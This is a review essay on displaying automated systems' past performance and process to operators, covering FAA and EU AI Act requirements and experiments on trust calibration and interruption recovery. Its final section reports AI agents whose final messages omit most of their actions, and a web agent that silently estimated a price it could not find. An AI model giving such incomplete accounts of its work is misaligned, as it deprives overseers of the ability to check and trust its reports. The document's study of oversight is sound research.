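A display that shows only exceptions saves the most reading when a system is reliable. But it omits routine successes, so operators can't use it to calculate a success rate. Thirty errors in icing conditions would be alarming if the aid had handled 100 such cases, but reassuring if it had handled 10,000. A blank display could also mean either that all is well or that the monitoring has stopped. The FAA's 2003 standard recommends that a system with no incidents for a long time give some sign that it is still monitoring. That sign would not reveal faults that the designer's test for an exception cannot detect. For example, an exceptions display that relied on the Royal Majesty's position alarm would have stayed blank until the ship ran aground.

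Designers can also move information to a time when the operator is less busy. Christopher Miller, who studies how people work with automation, calls this "displaced" transparency. Before the task, a briefing or training course can explain how the system behaves and when it tends to fail. The FAA standard, for example, recommends training users to recognise the conditions in which automation is unreliable. After the task, the operator can go through a full log without time pressure.

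This method leaves out of the task display anything that has changed since the briefing. A pilot who learned about the icing aid in March will not know about a software update in May. The method also relies on memory, and the FAA standard states that recognising the relevant conditions may add to the user's workload. A review after the flight comes too late to help on that flight, but it can improve the pilot's judgement on the next one.

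### An icon that users have to learn

The Dynamic Icon, or DICON, shows how simplifying a display can create a different burden. De Visser and colleagues designed it to convey uncertainty and trust at a glance. As Chen and colleagues describe it, a single symbol contains five levels of evidence:

- the current support and the known risk
- the current best assumption and the net risk
- disagreement about the risk
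- gaps in the information about the risk
- the quality of the evidence

The icon conveys these through panels, positions and colours. Green stands for trust, black for miscalibration and red for resolution.

Chen and colleagues see two potential drawbacks to the icon. It has too many combinations for users to remember and recall quickly, so it would take a long time to learn. Two versions can also differ by only one small change, which makes them easy to misread. Even if each of the five levels had only three possible values, the icon would have 243 forms, and each would differ from ten others in a single element.

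The colours may make learning harder. Cha and colleagues list the principle that a colour should mean the same thing on every display a person uses, but red often means danger elsewhere. Rovira and colleagues, whose work Chen and colleagues also describe, used a simpler code for the reliability of information about matters such as travel time and exposure to threats. Green meant fully reliable, yellow partly reliable and red deteriorated. When demands were high, performance fell less among people who had this information than among people who did not. A three-colour code discards far more information than DICON does, including why reliability is poor, but people can learn it in seconds.

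DICON would reduce reading time during the task, after operators had spent time learning it. That might suit an operator who uses it every day, but someone who sees it a few times a year would probably do better with a short sentence.

### A small history display for the icing aid

Published guidance gives designers few examples of history displays. Cha and colleagues' report on visualisation reproduces one picture of a display of past performance from other researchers, but does not explain how the display works.

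The icing aid can serve as a test case. Suppose its new version has been right in all five icing cases with a known outcome, and that two more are unresolved because the crew descended. A small display for a pilot about to enter icing conditions could have five lines:

- Updated 3 May. Older results come from the previous version.
- This version in icing: right 5 of 5, 2 unknown.
- Previous version in icing: right 70 of 100, 50 unknown.
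- Estimates ice from air temperature. For light ice only.
- 14:20 Switched to backup temperature sensor.

At the reading speed assumed earlier, these 45 words take about 11 seconds to read, not counting time to think about them. They cover all three of Lee and See's kinds of information. The restriction to light ice concerns purpose, and the two counts concern performance. The rest is process, including two events from its history.

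The full log would have at least one entry for each of about 1,100 cases. At two seconds an entry, reading it would take about 37 minutes. Keeping only the 157 icing cases would cut this to about five minutes, which is still too long for a pilot approaching a cloud. The table compares what the pilot could learn from each.

| Question | Small display | Full log |
|---|---|---|
| Do the older results come from the same software? | Answered in the first line | Answered, once the pilot finds the update |
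| How often has the aid been right in ice? | Answered for each version | Answered after filtering and counting |
| Has anything about the aid changed on this flight? | Answered in the last line | Answered, among the flight's other entries |
| Did its errors in ice make crews stay too long or descend needlessly? | Not answered | Answered where the outcome is known |
| Do its errors cluster at certain temperatures? | Not answered | Answered if each entry includes the temperature |
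| Was the advice right in the unresolved cases? | Not answered | Not answered |
| How will it perform in severe ice? | Not answered, but the pilot sees that it is for light ice only | Not answered |

Of the details the simplified display omits, the type of error probably matters most to the pilot. Staying too long in ice can be dangerous, while a needless descent may only waste fuel. A designer could split the 30 known errors into these two types by adding another line. The pattern across temperatures matters more to the engineers who maintain the aid, and they can study the log after the flight.

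Choosing which cases to display creates a less obvious risk. If the aid selects the weather category, it will do so from air temperature. In a cloud where temperature is a poor guide, it could miss the ice and display its near-perfect clear-weather record just when its advice was least reliable. Letting the pilot choose the category, or always showing both records, would avoid this but take a little more effort.

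The display uses counts partly because people misread percentages near the top of the scale. Chen and colleagues point out that a rise from 95 to 99 per cent looks slight, although the odds of success increase from 19:1 to 99:1. Some of the research they cite found that people judged probabilities better when given frequencies, such as counts, but other research found that the usual errors remained.

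### What official rules require

The FAA's design standard applies to systems the agency buys and runs, such as those for air traffic control, so it would not govern an aid in an airline's cockpit. The current edition, Ahlstrom's *Human Factors Design Standard* (2016), replaced the 2003 edition, which required designers to let users monitor automated systems, with status and trend information "as needed". Trend information is a kind of history, but the 2003 rule did not specify its length or form.

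Cardosi and colleagues wrote a new automation chapter for the standard, but the chapter is still a proposal. It would require transparency, defined much as Chen and colleagues define it, so that users can understand what a system is doing, why, and what it will do next. Under the draft, decision aids should indicate how certain their analysis is and present only the information essential to the task. None of the draft's 27 rules on decision aids calls for a record of the aid's past results.

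The EU's AI Act deals with records more directly, in three articles that cover systems it classes as high-risk. None of the three applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, sets their start date at 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include biometric identification, and at 2 August 2028 for AI covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

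Aviation is a partial exception because the amending regulation applies the three articles to aircraft only indirectly. It requires those who write EU aviation rules to take the articles into account for AI that serves as a safety component. Whether the icing aid would count as a safety component depends on its intended purpose. The regulation's preamble includes systems meant to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, but excludes those meant only to assist the user.

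According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks, monitoring the system once it is on the market, and helping the organisation that uses the system monitor its operation. For remote biometric identification, the article lists minimum contents, including the start and end of each use and the people who checked the results. The article does not require that the log show whether a match was correct, or that the operator see the log during the task. A log that is useful to investigators but not to the officer on watch, like the Royal Majesty's bell log, could therefore satisfy much of the article.

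*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, software versions and errors are not enough for high-risk work that people and AI do together. It attributes many serious failures to confusion about who is responsible for what, or to oversight that nobody carries out. A log of the icing aid's advice would not show whether the pilot had read it. Recording such interactions would help investigators, but it would also make the log longer.

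*Article 13* requires a system to be transparent enough for the organisation that uses it (the "deployer") to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The system must also come with instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". Conciseness and completeness conflict, and the article gives no guidance on how to balance them. Instructions are also a form of displaced transparency, because people receive them before the task, and they cannot include anything that has happened since the maker wrote them.

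Article 14, which comes closest to the operator's situation, requires makers to design high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limitations, detect anomalies, and stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output. A history display could help with each of these, but the article does not require one, and a maker could argue that a simpler interface without a history allows more effective oversight.

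## Experiments that showed operators a system's past performance

If a history display works as Lee hoped, people who learn that a system has outperformed them should rely on it more. Researchers began testing this in the late 1990s by giving students an automated aid's score, and most of the students ignored it. Several later experiments replaced the score with a different kind of evidence, the aid's own estimate of how likely it was to be right.

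### A better aid that most students ignored

Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, describe experiments in which students viewed about 200 slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post, for about three-quarters of a second each. About half of the slides contained one camouflaged soldier, who was easy to spot in some and hard in others. After each slide, the students answered whether a soldier was there and rated how sure they were. They then saw the verdict of an automated aid, the "contrast detector".

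After the last slide, the researchers told some students how many errors the students and the aid had made. Each student then chose whether to earn coupons for their own answers or the aid's, at 50 cents in cafeteria credit for every correct answer in ten randomly chosen trials. Among those who had learned that the aid was far better than they were, 81 per cent still chose their own answers. In a related study by Moes, Knox and others, students learned that the aid had made half as many errors as they had over 200 trials, and 67 per cent chose to ignore it.

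These results raise doubts about the case for history displays, because the students had both their own score and the aid's for the same slides and did not need to calculate anything.

The stakes were low, however. If a student had been wrong on 40 slides and the aid on 20, the student could expect to earn $4.00 over ten paid trials from their own answers and $4.50 from the aid's. Preferring their own judgement would have cost them 50 cents' worth of cafeteria food. A ship's officer would have far more reason to choose the better source. A gap of 40 errors to 20 would rarely arise by chance, but a gap of 10 to 5 easily could.

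Nearly a quarter of the students in one of the experiments explained their choice by saying that they did not trust the aid as much as themselves. They may have doubted the scores, or accepted them and still preferred to rely on their own judgment. *Automation usage decisions* (Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce, 2007) calls the first an appraisal error, in which a person misjudges whether they or the aid would do better. The second is an intent error, in which the person knows the aid would do better but chooses not to use it. Beck and colleagues found that feedback on performance worked better when they combined it with scenario training. That fits the distinction, because a record of performance can correct an appraisal error but gives no new information to someone who already accepts the figures.

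In another experiment in the 2001 report, Dzindolet and colleagues showed students the aid's verdict before they answered, and the bias reversed. The students knew that the aid was right 60, 75 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on their group, and they could take as long as they liked. Their probability of error was 0.27 when the aid was wrong and 0.13 when it was right, so they were more prone to misuse than to disuse, whatever the aid's reliability.

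Dzindolet and colleagues attribute the difference to automation bias, people's tendency to use an automated verdict as a shortcut instead of looking for themselves. Their comparison is indirect, since one experiment counted errors slide by slide and the other recorded a single choice at the end. They also note that the students learned the aid's reliability early in the task, and suggest that feedback after every trial might have had more effect. Even so, summaries of the aid's accuracy did not prevent students who saw a score from disusing the aid when they had already committed to an answer, or students who saw a reliability figure from misusing it when its answer came first.

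### Giving a reason for the errors

Part of the problem may be that people expect too much of automation. Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2002), in *The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids*, report three experiments with nearly 275 students on a visual detection task. In questionnaires the students favoured automated aids over human ones, but during the task they were more likely to disuse an automated aid than a human one. To explain this, the researchers propose that people start with a "perfect automation" schema but expect another person to make occasional mistakes.

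*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies in which students looked for camouflaged soldiers with the help of an automated aid. The students at first considered the aid trustworthy. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. The explanation increased both trust and reliance, even when the aid did not deserve the trust.

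An explanation of this kind is information about process. For example, the students might learn that the aid can make errors when a shadow resembles a human figure. If they can see which slides have strong shadows, they can discount the aid's answers on those slides and accept them on the rest. If they cannot, the explanation only makes the errors seem excusable. Either way, it does not include an error rate, so the students cannot use it to tell whether the aid is wrong on 5 per cent of slides or 40 per cent.

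This weakens the argument for adding process information to a display whenever results are hard to interpret. A designer who explains an aid's errors should put a count beside the explanation, such as "wrong on 12 of 30 slides with strong shadows". The operator then has a reason to expect errors in certain conditions and some idea of how many to expect.

### Pilots who saw a trend of the aid's confidence

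*Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) reports the best-known experiment in favour of a display that includes some history. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with an aid that used a neural network to help them detect and handle in-flight icing. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability. The other half saw a continually updated display of the aid's confidence, which was its own estimate of how likely it was to be right in the case at hand.

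Price (2012) reports in a Clemson University dissertation, *Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems*, that the overall reliability figure was 70 per cent. The confidence display covered the current case and the previous four so that pilots could see a trend.

The pilots with the confidence display had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing. They were more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work, and they estimated the aid's accuracy better. According to Price, the pilots who knew only the overall figure made twice as many errors on the main task. They were also more likely to follow wrong advice, especially when they were busy.

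The less successful group of pilots in this experiment received an overall reliability figure, which is the shortest possible performance history. The figure did not help them decide which 30 per cent of the advice to reject. An accurate estimate that changes from case to case does help with that decision.

It is less clear whether the history in the display helped. The successful group saw the current estimate with four earlier ones, and no group saw the current estimate alone. The earlier estimates may have helped the pilots notice that conditions were getting worse for the aid, or the pilots may have ignored them.

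A history of an aid's confidence also does not show whether its advice was right. If its confidence over five cases runs 90, 85, 70, 60 and 40 per cent, the pilot learns only that it is falling. An overconfident aid could show a steady 90 per cent while most of its advice was wrong. Checking whether advice given at 80 per cent confidence is right 80 per cent of the time requires comparing many past estimates with what happened.

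An estimate of confidence can reveal problems that a record of results would miss. Price gives the example of a satellite navigation system that calculates its confidence from the number of satellites in contact, the strength of their signals and the age of its maps. If the Royal Majesty's receiver had shown such a figure on the bridge, the figure would have dropped when the antenna cable came loose. A confidence trend is closer to a history of process than of performance, because it tracks changes in the quality of the system's inputs.

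McGuirl and Sarter also asked the pilots to watch a panel for an equipment failure, which happened once in each session. Every pilot in both groups missed it. Price reports that McGuirl and Sarter took this as a sign that the confidence display placed no extra demand on attention. Price objects that, because every pilot missed the failure, the result cannot show whether one group had less attention to spare.

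### Students who saw a confidence figure

Spain and Bliss (2009), in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, tested whether people would follow a confidence figure from one case to the next. Their 41 undergraduates looked for an enemy target in simulated radar images, each shown for one second. After the image disappeared, an aid indicated with 75, 50 or 25 per cent confidence that a target was present. In a quarter of the trials the students had no aid. They completed 192 trials in about an hour and learned after each one whether they had been right.

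The confidence figures were accurate. A target was present in 75 per cent of the trials at 75 per cent confidence, and likewise at 50 and 25 per cent. When the images were clear, the students reported a target in an average of 18.4 of the 24 trials at 75 per cent confidence, 12.5 at 50 per cent and 8.2 at 25 per cent.

Spain and Bliss also found what they considered a drawback. When a clear image contained no target, students wrongly reported one 63 per cent of the time at 75 per cent confidence, but 36 per cent of the time without the aid. They compare this to automation bias.

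The higher false-alarm rate may be less serious than it looks, because the students made about the same number of false alarms with the highly confident aid as with none. At 75 per cent confidence, only 6 of the 24 trials had no target, so a rate of 63 per cent comes to slightly under four false alarms. Without the aid, 12 of the 24 trials had no target, so a rate of 36 per cent comes to slightly over four. People should also be more willing to report a target when they know that one is probably there.

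If anything, the students seem to have given the confidence figure too little weight. Their averages imply that they were right in about 70 per cent of the clear-image trials at both 75 and 25 per cent confidence. They would have been right in 75 per cent if they had ignored the image and always answered "target" at the higher level and "no target" at the lower one.

Price doubted that results like these would carry over to everyday decisions, and ran two studies. In the first, 30 young adults read confidence levels from 11 types of display while playing a game similar to Tetris. All the displays were quick to read. A pie chart with a number beside it took 1.6 seconds on average, and a cartoon face that looked happier as confidence rose took 1.9 seconds.

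The second study compared four of these displays with no display. The 100 participants, all young adults, each chose a prescription drug plan 60 times from tables of 15 plans, with 45 seconds for each choice. An aid recommended one plan. Participants could accept it, reject it or "peek" at four alternatives before deciding, and they learned after each trial whether they had chosen correctly. Four groups of 20 saw the aid's confidence, one group each as a number, a pie chart, labelled categories or a face, and a fifth group of 20 did not see it.

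Price also varied whether the aid's confidence figure predicted its accuracy. In one block of 30 trials, the aid displayed 25, 50 or 75 per cent confidence and was right that often. In the other block, it was right about 67 per cent of the time whatever confidence it displayed. Ideally, people would rely on the figure in the first block and ignore it in the second.

The type of display made no significant difference to trust, accuracy or speed. The table gives average reliance, which Price measured on a scale from 1 (rejecting the recommendation at once) to 4 (accepting it at once). People who peeked first scored 2 or 3. Participants with no display could not see the confidence level, but Price sorted their trials by it too.

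| Block and group | 25% confidence | 50% confidence | 75% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence matched accuracy, display shown | 2.10 | 2.62 | 3.15 |
| Confidence matched accuracy, no display | 2.19 | 2.49 | 2.94 |
| Aid right 67% of the time, display shown | 2.65 | 3.38 | 3.13 |
| Aid right 67% of the time, no display | 2.78 | 3.54 | 2.99 |

In the first block, reliance rose with the aid's accuracy even among people who could not see its confidence. They could use the table to check whether the recommended plan met the criteria, so they needed the confidence figure less. Reliance rose slightly more steeply among people who saw the display, by 1.05 points compared with 0.75, so the display may have helped a little.

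Price concluded from the second block that a low confidence figure can do harm, because people who saw 25 per cent confidence relied less on an aid that was right two-thirds of the time. The last row of the table casts doubt on this, because people who never saw the figure also relied on the aid least in those trials and most in the trials at 50 per cent. Something else about the trials must have differed between the levels, perhaps how hard the questions were. The two blocks are also hard to compare, as Price acknowledges, because the aid was right half the time in the first and two-thirds of the time in the second.

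Her broader doubt is more persuasive. An accurate confidence figure is difficult and expensive to calculate, and it may add little when users can check the advice themselves. In such cases, she thinks designers might do better to offer alternatives that are easy to check. McGuirl and Sarter's pilots had no table of right answers and could discover that the advice was wrong only by flying the aircraft and seeing what happened. This may be why the display helped them more than it helped Price's participants, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

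Price criticises both earlier experiments for lacking a group that received no confidence or reliability information, and recommends that every future test include one. Spain and Bliss did run trials without the aid, but these removed both its advice and its confidence figure, so they do not show the effect of the figure alone.

### Formats, claims and experience

Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011), whose work Chen and colleagues cite in support of simplified displays, found that the way a display presents an aid's reliability can affect how well people use the aid. Their participants used an aid that identified targets in simulated combat. The display showed the aid's reliability as either a pie chart or a random mesh pattern, either in the same graphic as the target's identity or separately. People relied on the aid more appropriately when a single graphic showed both, and those who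 saw the mesh were better at telling targets apart than those who saw the pie chart.

This does not necessarily contradict Price, who varied the graphic but always showed it above the aid's recommendation, as a separate item. Neyedli and colleagues also varied whether people had to combine two items, the burden that Lee's integrated displays should remove. Their experiment supports that part of his proposal. It provides little evidence about showing history, because people saw how reliable the aid was but not the past cases behind the figure.

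What people hear about a system's quality before they use it can keep influencing them after they have used it. Spain and Bliss gave all their students the same aid with one of two invented descriptions. One group read that it was highly advanced and had superior test scores, and the other that it was obsolete and had inferior ones. The students got feedback after every trial, but the descriptions still affected their answers when the images were poor. When the aid was 75 per cent confident, the first group reported a target in an average of 20.3 of 24 trials and the second in 17.8. At 50 per cent confidence, the averages were 15.7 and 12.8. The description had no significant effect when the images were clear enough for students to judge for themselves.

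*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) reports large randomised experiments with members of the public. The experiments separated a model's stated accuracy, measured on data set aside for testing, from the accuracy people observed when they used it. Both affected how often people changed their own predictions to match the model's and how much they said they trusted it. The effect of the stated accuracy could also depend on the observed accuracy.

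A history display gives a figure for the system's past performance, so operators will weigh it against what they have seen. This is sensible if the figure comes from laboratory tests and conditions at work are different, but a mistake if it summarises a thousand relevant cases and the operator has seen ten. A display could help operators decide which to believe by stating where its figure comes from and how many cases it covers.

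### Estimates from outside the system

A system's estimate of its own chances is only as good as its model of itself, and one remedy is to have something else make the estimate. *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (Taylor, 2022), a set of conference slides, describes a prototype for a pilot whose aircraft flies itself in a dogfight. The pilot can take over at any time but has other tasks to do. In a virtual-reality version of the cockpit, the head-mounted display included the line "W30: 75", meaning a 75 per cent chance of winning in the next 30 seconds.

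A separate assessor calculates this figure from how the autopilot has performed in similar situations. The method follows Lee and See's advice to show how performance depends on the situation, and displays the result in six characters. The pilot does not see how many earlier fights the estimate is based on.

Taylor's early findings are mixed. Pilots found it useful to see whether the autopilot classed the fight as offensive, neutral or defensive, though some wanted this only when the aircraft was on the defensive. The chance of winning was hard to calculate. Taylor thinks the estimate would have to be reliable to be useful, and would probably need to combine the outside assessment with the system's own. The autopilot also revised its assessments several times a second, so the display had to slow the updates enough for people to follow. The slides don't compare these pilots with pilots who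 flew without the cues, so they are better evidence of the design's difficulties than of its benefits.

Taylor also describes work by Okamura and Yamada (2020) that suggests when an operator needs such information. They compare three probabilities:

- P(auto), the chance that the system will succeed at a task
- P(man), the chance that the person will succeed by doing it manually
- P(trust), the person's own estimate of P(auto)

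Over-trust occurs when an operator believes that the system succeeds more often than they do, but it actually succeeds less often. Under-trust is the opposite error. Suppose an operator succeeds 80 per cent of the time and the system 90 per cent. If the operator estimates the system's success rate at 82 per cent, the estimate is well off but still leads to the right choice, which is to use the system. An estimate of 78 per cent leads to disuse.

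By this definition, a record only has to be accurate enough to show operators whether the system is more reliable than they are. Okamura and Yamada recommend giving a cue only when trust needs correcting. They tested four cues, and people who received any of them had better-calibrated trust than people who received none. This approach would keep a history off the screen most of the time, but the display would need a good estimate of the operator's ability and trust as well as the system's reliability. It also would not help with intent errors, because students who believed the contrast detector was better than they were, but still chose their own answers, already had P(trust) on the correct side of P(man).

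### What the experiments leave untested

Most of these experiments were short. Spain and Bliss's took about an hour, and McGuirl and Sarter's pilots made 28 approaches, whereas the officers of the Royal Majesty had relied on their receiver for three and a half years. Habits may form even within a few days. In Lee and Moray's experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant, participants worked for two hours a day over three days. After choosing manual or automatic control for a subsystem, they rarely switched during that session, even after a failure. Showing operators a system's record after months of routine may therefore influence them less than showing them the same record on their first day.

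Except for the instructor pilots, nearly all participants in the experiments with detailed results were novices. Of Price's 100 participants, 91 had never bought a prescription drug plan. Experts may read a system's record more critically because they know which past cases resemble the present one, but they may also be more confident in themselves and have more reason to dismiss the record.

In the soldier-spotting experiments, and in those of Spain and Bliss and of Price, the experimenters also set the aid's accuracy in advance and knew the right answer to every trial. These conditions favour a track record, because its value is limited mainly by changes to the system and by outcomes that never become known. An overall score that students ignored under these conditions is unlikely to be more persuasive when a third of the outcomes are missing. But people have little reason to consult a stable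 aid's history, because after 100 trials they have a fair idea of how good it is.

The largest gap is that none of these experiments compared a history of five cases with one of fifty, or a total with a breakdown by type of case, and none showed people a history of the system's purpose or process. The students in the soldier-spotting experiments saw one total for about 200 slides, and the pilots saw five confidence estimates. The experiments therefore cannot show how much history is enough, or when it becomes too much. To test whether the four previous estimates helped at all, McGuirl and Sarter's design would need only one more group of 15 pilots, who would see only the current estimate.

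## Experiments with logs, replays and timelines of what happened

An operator can know that a system is right 95 per cent of the time without knowing what it did in the last two minutes. People who look away from a display, or who supervise several systems at once, have to work that out when they return. A record of events or steps should make this easier. Researchers have tested tables, replays and timelines with people monitoring aircraft or directing drones and, more recently, step-by-step records with people checking the work of AI agents.

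### What people miss when they look away

Most displays show only the current situation. St. John and Smallman (2006) explain in *Getting Back Up to Speed* that, to notice a change unaided, operators have to remember how things stood before, compare that with what they see now, and work out which object is which. The last step may be nearly impossible if a map is crowded with similar aircraft that have all moved in the meantime. In one of the experiments described below, people who had only a map missed 30 per cent of the significant changes that happened while they were watching and up to 48 per cent of those that happened while the screen was blank.

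Operators who supervise several vehicles have the same problem even when they stay at their stations, because attending to one vehicle interrupts their monitoring of the others.

The simplest remedy is a list of messages, such as a chat window. Reading a message is easier than finding a change on a map, but St. John and Smallman point out that new messages distract people from their main task, chat has no summary of which messages matter most, and its text is separate from the map. Scott, Mercier and colleagues add in *Assisting Interruption Recovery in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* that operators must pick out the new event from the other messages and relate its timestamp to the current time.

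*Making intelligent systems team players* (Malin, Schreckenghost and colleagues, 1991) examined NASA's systems for managing faults in real time and recommended improvements to their interfaces. *How to make automated systems team players* (Christoffersen and Woods, 2002) set out two basic requirements for automation. Users should be able to see what automated agents are doing and what they will do next ("observability"), and they should be able to redirect those agents. Under the first requirement, a record of the past is useful to the extent that it helps people understand the present or the future.

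### A table of changes and an instant replay

Harvey Smallman and Mark St. John, who designed displays for naval air defence, developed a table called CHEX, short for Change History Explicit. Software detects each significant change to an aircraft and adds a line with the time, the aircraft's number and a short description. Selecting a line highlights the aircraft on the map.

Smallman and St. John, in *Improving Recovery from Multi-task Interruptions Using an Intelligent Change Awareness Tool*, review two experiments with the tool, CHEX. In the first, undergraduates looked for the most threatening changes among 13 or 40 aircraft, both while watching and after doing mental arithmetic. With only the map, they identified 34 per cent of the critical changes. A chronological list of changes improved on this, but adding red circles around the changed aircraft did not help further. CHEX did best.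 On the crowded map, it improved the speed of identifying changes by 80 per cent over the map alone and by 40 per cent over the circles. St. John and Smallman later reported a smaller advantage over the circles, saying that participants took 29 per cent more time with them than with CHEX, but did not limit this figure to the crowded map.

The plain list contained the same changes as CHEX, so CHEX's advantage came from letting users sort the table and find each aircraft on the map. This is more consistent with Lee's advice to integrate displays than with the idea that a shorter history is always better.

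*Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task*, by St. John, Smallman and Manes, describes in detail the second experiment, which compared CHEX with instant replay. Thirty-five people each used one of five tools to monitor about 50 aircraft in three 15-minute scenarios. The screen went blank five times in each scenario, for either 30 seconds or two minutes. One group had only the map. A second could replay everything since the start of the last interruption at 20 times normal speed, and a third had the same replay with red triangles marking the aircraft that had changed. A fourth group had the triangles without the replay, and the fifth had CHEX.

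The table gives the results for three of the tools. The times do not include the interruptions themselves.

| Tool | Time to report a change seen live | Time to report a change after an interruption | Changes reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map only | 17 seconds | 23 seconds | About 60% |
| Instant replay | 22 seconds | 32 seconds | About 60% |
| CHEX table | 1 second | 10 seconds | 100% |

Replay made people slower and no better at detecting changes. They still had to spot each change themselves, now at high speed, and could not watch the live map at the same time. Adding triangles to mark the changed aircraft in the replay raised detection to nearly 80 per cent. Triangles without a replay left few changes unreported but led to more wrong reports than any other tool, because people often had to guess how a marked aircraft had changed.

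St. John and colleagues infer people's preferences from their behaviour. Participants kept using the basic replay despite its poor results, on average 31 times in the first scenario, 34 in the second and 31 in the third. The researchers see this as misplaced faith in realistic displays. However, it is weak evidence of a preference, because nobody in the replay groups had CHEX as an alternative or could see how people without a replay were doing. The first experiment measured confidence, which fell by 26 per cent among people who had done the task with only the map and rose among those who had used CHEX.

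The experimental conditions suited CHEX unusually well. Its software caught every significant change, and the participants' only task was to report those changes, so they could largely work through the table line by line. Software in real use would miss some important changes and list some trivial ones. CHEX also recorded what other aircraft did, not what an automated system did on the operator's behalf. The experiments therefore give good evidence about how to present a record of events, but only indirect evidence about showing operators a history of a system's own process.

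St. John and Smallman also describe a version for supervising missions, in which a row of icons showed the sender and topic of each message. After an interruption, people found summary information more easily from the icons than by searching chat messages. In this task, putting new messages on the map worked better than making people select them first, even though it added clutter. The clutter may be worthwhile for a short time, because people who have just returned need to catch up before they do anything else.

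### A similar table in a busier task

Hodgetts, Tremblay and colleagues (2015), in *Decision support and vulnerability to interruption in a dynamic multitasking environment*, gave a table modelled on CHEX to people who had more to do. Their 62 students defended a simulated ship by classifying each aircraft from five pieces of information, judging how soon the hostile ones would arrive, and firing missiles at them. Twenty students had the table, 21 had no aid, and 21 had a timeline of when each aircraft would reach the ship, which is closer to a forecast than a history. In half of the four-minute scenarios, the display disappeared for 24 seconds while the students answered questions.

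Both aids slowed recovery. When the display came back, students with no aid took their first action after 2.1 seconds on average, compared with 2.6 seconds for those with the table and 3.0 for those with the timeline. Students with the timeline also destroyed hostile aircraft significantly later. Those with the table tended to destroy them later too, but the difference was not significant. The table group reported more mental load and time pressure than the group with no aid, although they spent only 5 per cent of the first 40 seconds after an interruption looking at the table.

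An aid that people hardly look at can still interfere with their work. Hodgetts and colleagues suggest that deciding whether to consult it takes effort, and that this extra load narrowed people's attention. Eye tracking showed that students with an aid moved their gaze between fewer parts of the screen after an interruption, which is consistent with this explanation.

The experiment's design made it hard for the table to help students recover from interruptions. No aircraft turned hostile during an interruption or within 20 seconds before or after one, so returning students had missed nothing vital. The screen never showed more than ten aircraft, compared with about 50 in the replay experiment, and the table listed every change, whether or not it mattered. But the table also did not improve the ship's defence, which was measured over whole scenarios, each with eight aircraft on course to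 hit the ship. A record that works well when operators only have to find changes may therefore be a burden when they also have to decide and act.

### Timelines for operators of unmanned aircraft

Scott and colleagues tested timelines on people who supervised automated vehicles, which is closer to the situation Lee had in mind. Nine students each managed four simulated unmanned aircraft for 35 minutes and left the room six times for about two minutes each. All had a message history with critical messages in red. Some also had a timeline with a row of icons for each aircraft and two more rows for threats and targets. Selecting an icon showed the map as it had been at that moment. One version of the timeline could also replay a chosen period at about ten times normal speed.

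The timelines made no significant difference to recovery time (p = 0.63). People who had one noticed 90 per cent of the events they had missed, compared with 75 per cent for those without, but Scott and colleagues report this only as a trend. They describe the improvement in simple decisions as significant, though its p-value of 0.102 was just above their lenient threshold of 0.1. Accuracy on complex decisions showed no sign of improving (p = 0.82). With nine people divided among three conditions, the study could have detected only very large effects.

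Several students found the timeline cluttered. The students relied on its icons for threats and targets before changing a plan. They used the icons for the aircraft's own actions, such as changing route or arming weapons, only to fill in the report of events that the researchers asked for afterwards. These action icons were the closest thing in the experiments to a history of process. The students seem to have needed to know what had happened to their mission, not each step the aircraft had taken. The action icons might have been the most useful part of the display in a different task, such as finding out why an aircraft had left its route.

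A second study, *Mitigating Supervisory-level Interruptions in Mission Control Operations* (Scott, Wan and colleagues, 2008), put 12 people in charge of a simulated team of drone operators protecting a convoy. Its timeline showed only four kinds of event: attacks on the convoy, lost aircraft, late strikes and changes in communication links. Again, the timeline made no significant difference to recovery time (p = 0.31). Participants with military experience tended to recover much more slowly with it, especially when they faced a complex decision. The researchers found better decisions with the timeline, mainly in complex situations, whereas any benefit in the first study was in simple ones.

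A later study by Sasangohar, Scott and Cummings (2014) had a more favourable result. According to the University of Waterloo's *Interruption Recovery Aids for Mission Control Operations* page, people given assistance recovered faster and more accurately. Together, the studies provide modest evidence that a timeline helps people notice what they have missed and choose a response, but the evidence that it saves time is inconsistent.

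### Checking what an AI agent did

Someone who gives an AI agent a task and comes back later is in much the same position as an operator returning to a display. The agent usually leaves a final message, but it omits most of the work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) found that coding agents' final messages referred to only about one action in eleven. To check the rest, a person has to read the agent's trace, which lists its steps, often with descriptions and screenshots.

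*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people supervise agents, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. All three used Magentic-UI, an interface for supervising an agent that browses the web.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. Among the attempts that finished, the person and agent together got the wrong result in one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe searches, and ten of twelve calculations of what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three people noticed, and none of them reached the right answer. Participants called the traces wordy and repetitive. Some saw a warning sign and carried on anyway, including one who noticed that the agent was not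 using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it.

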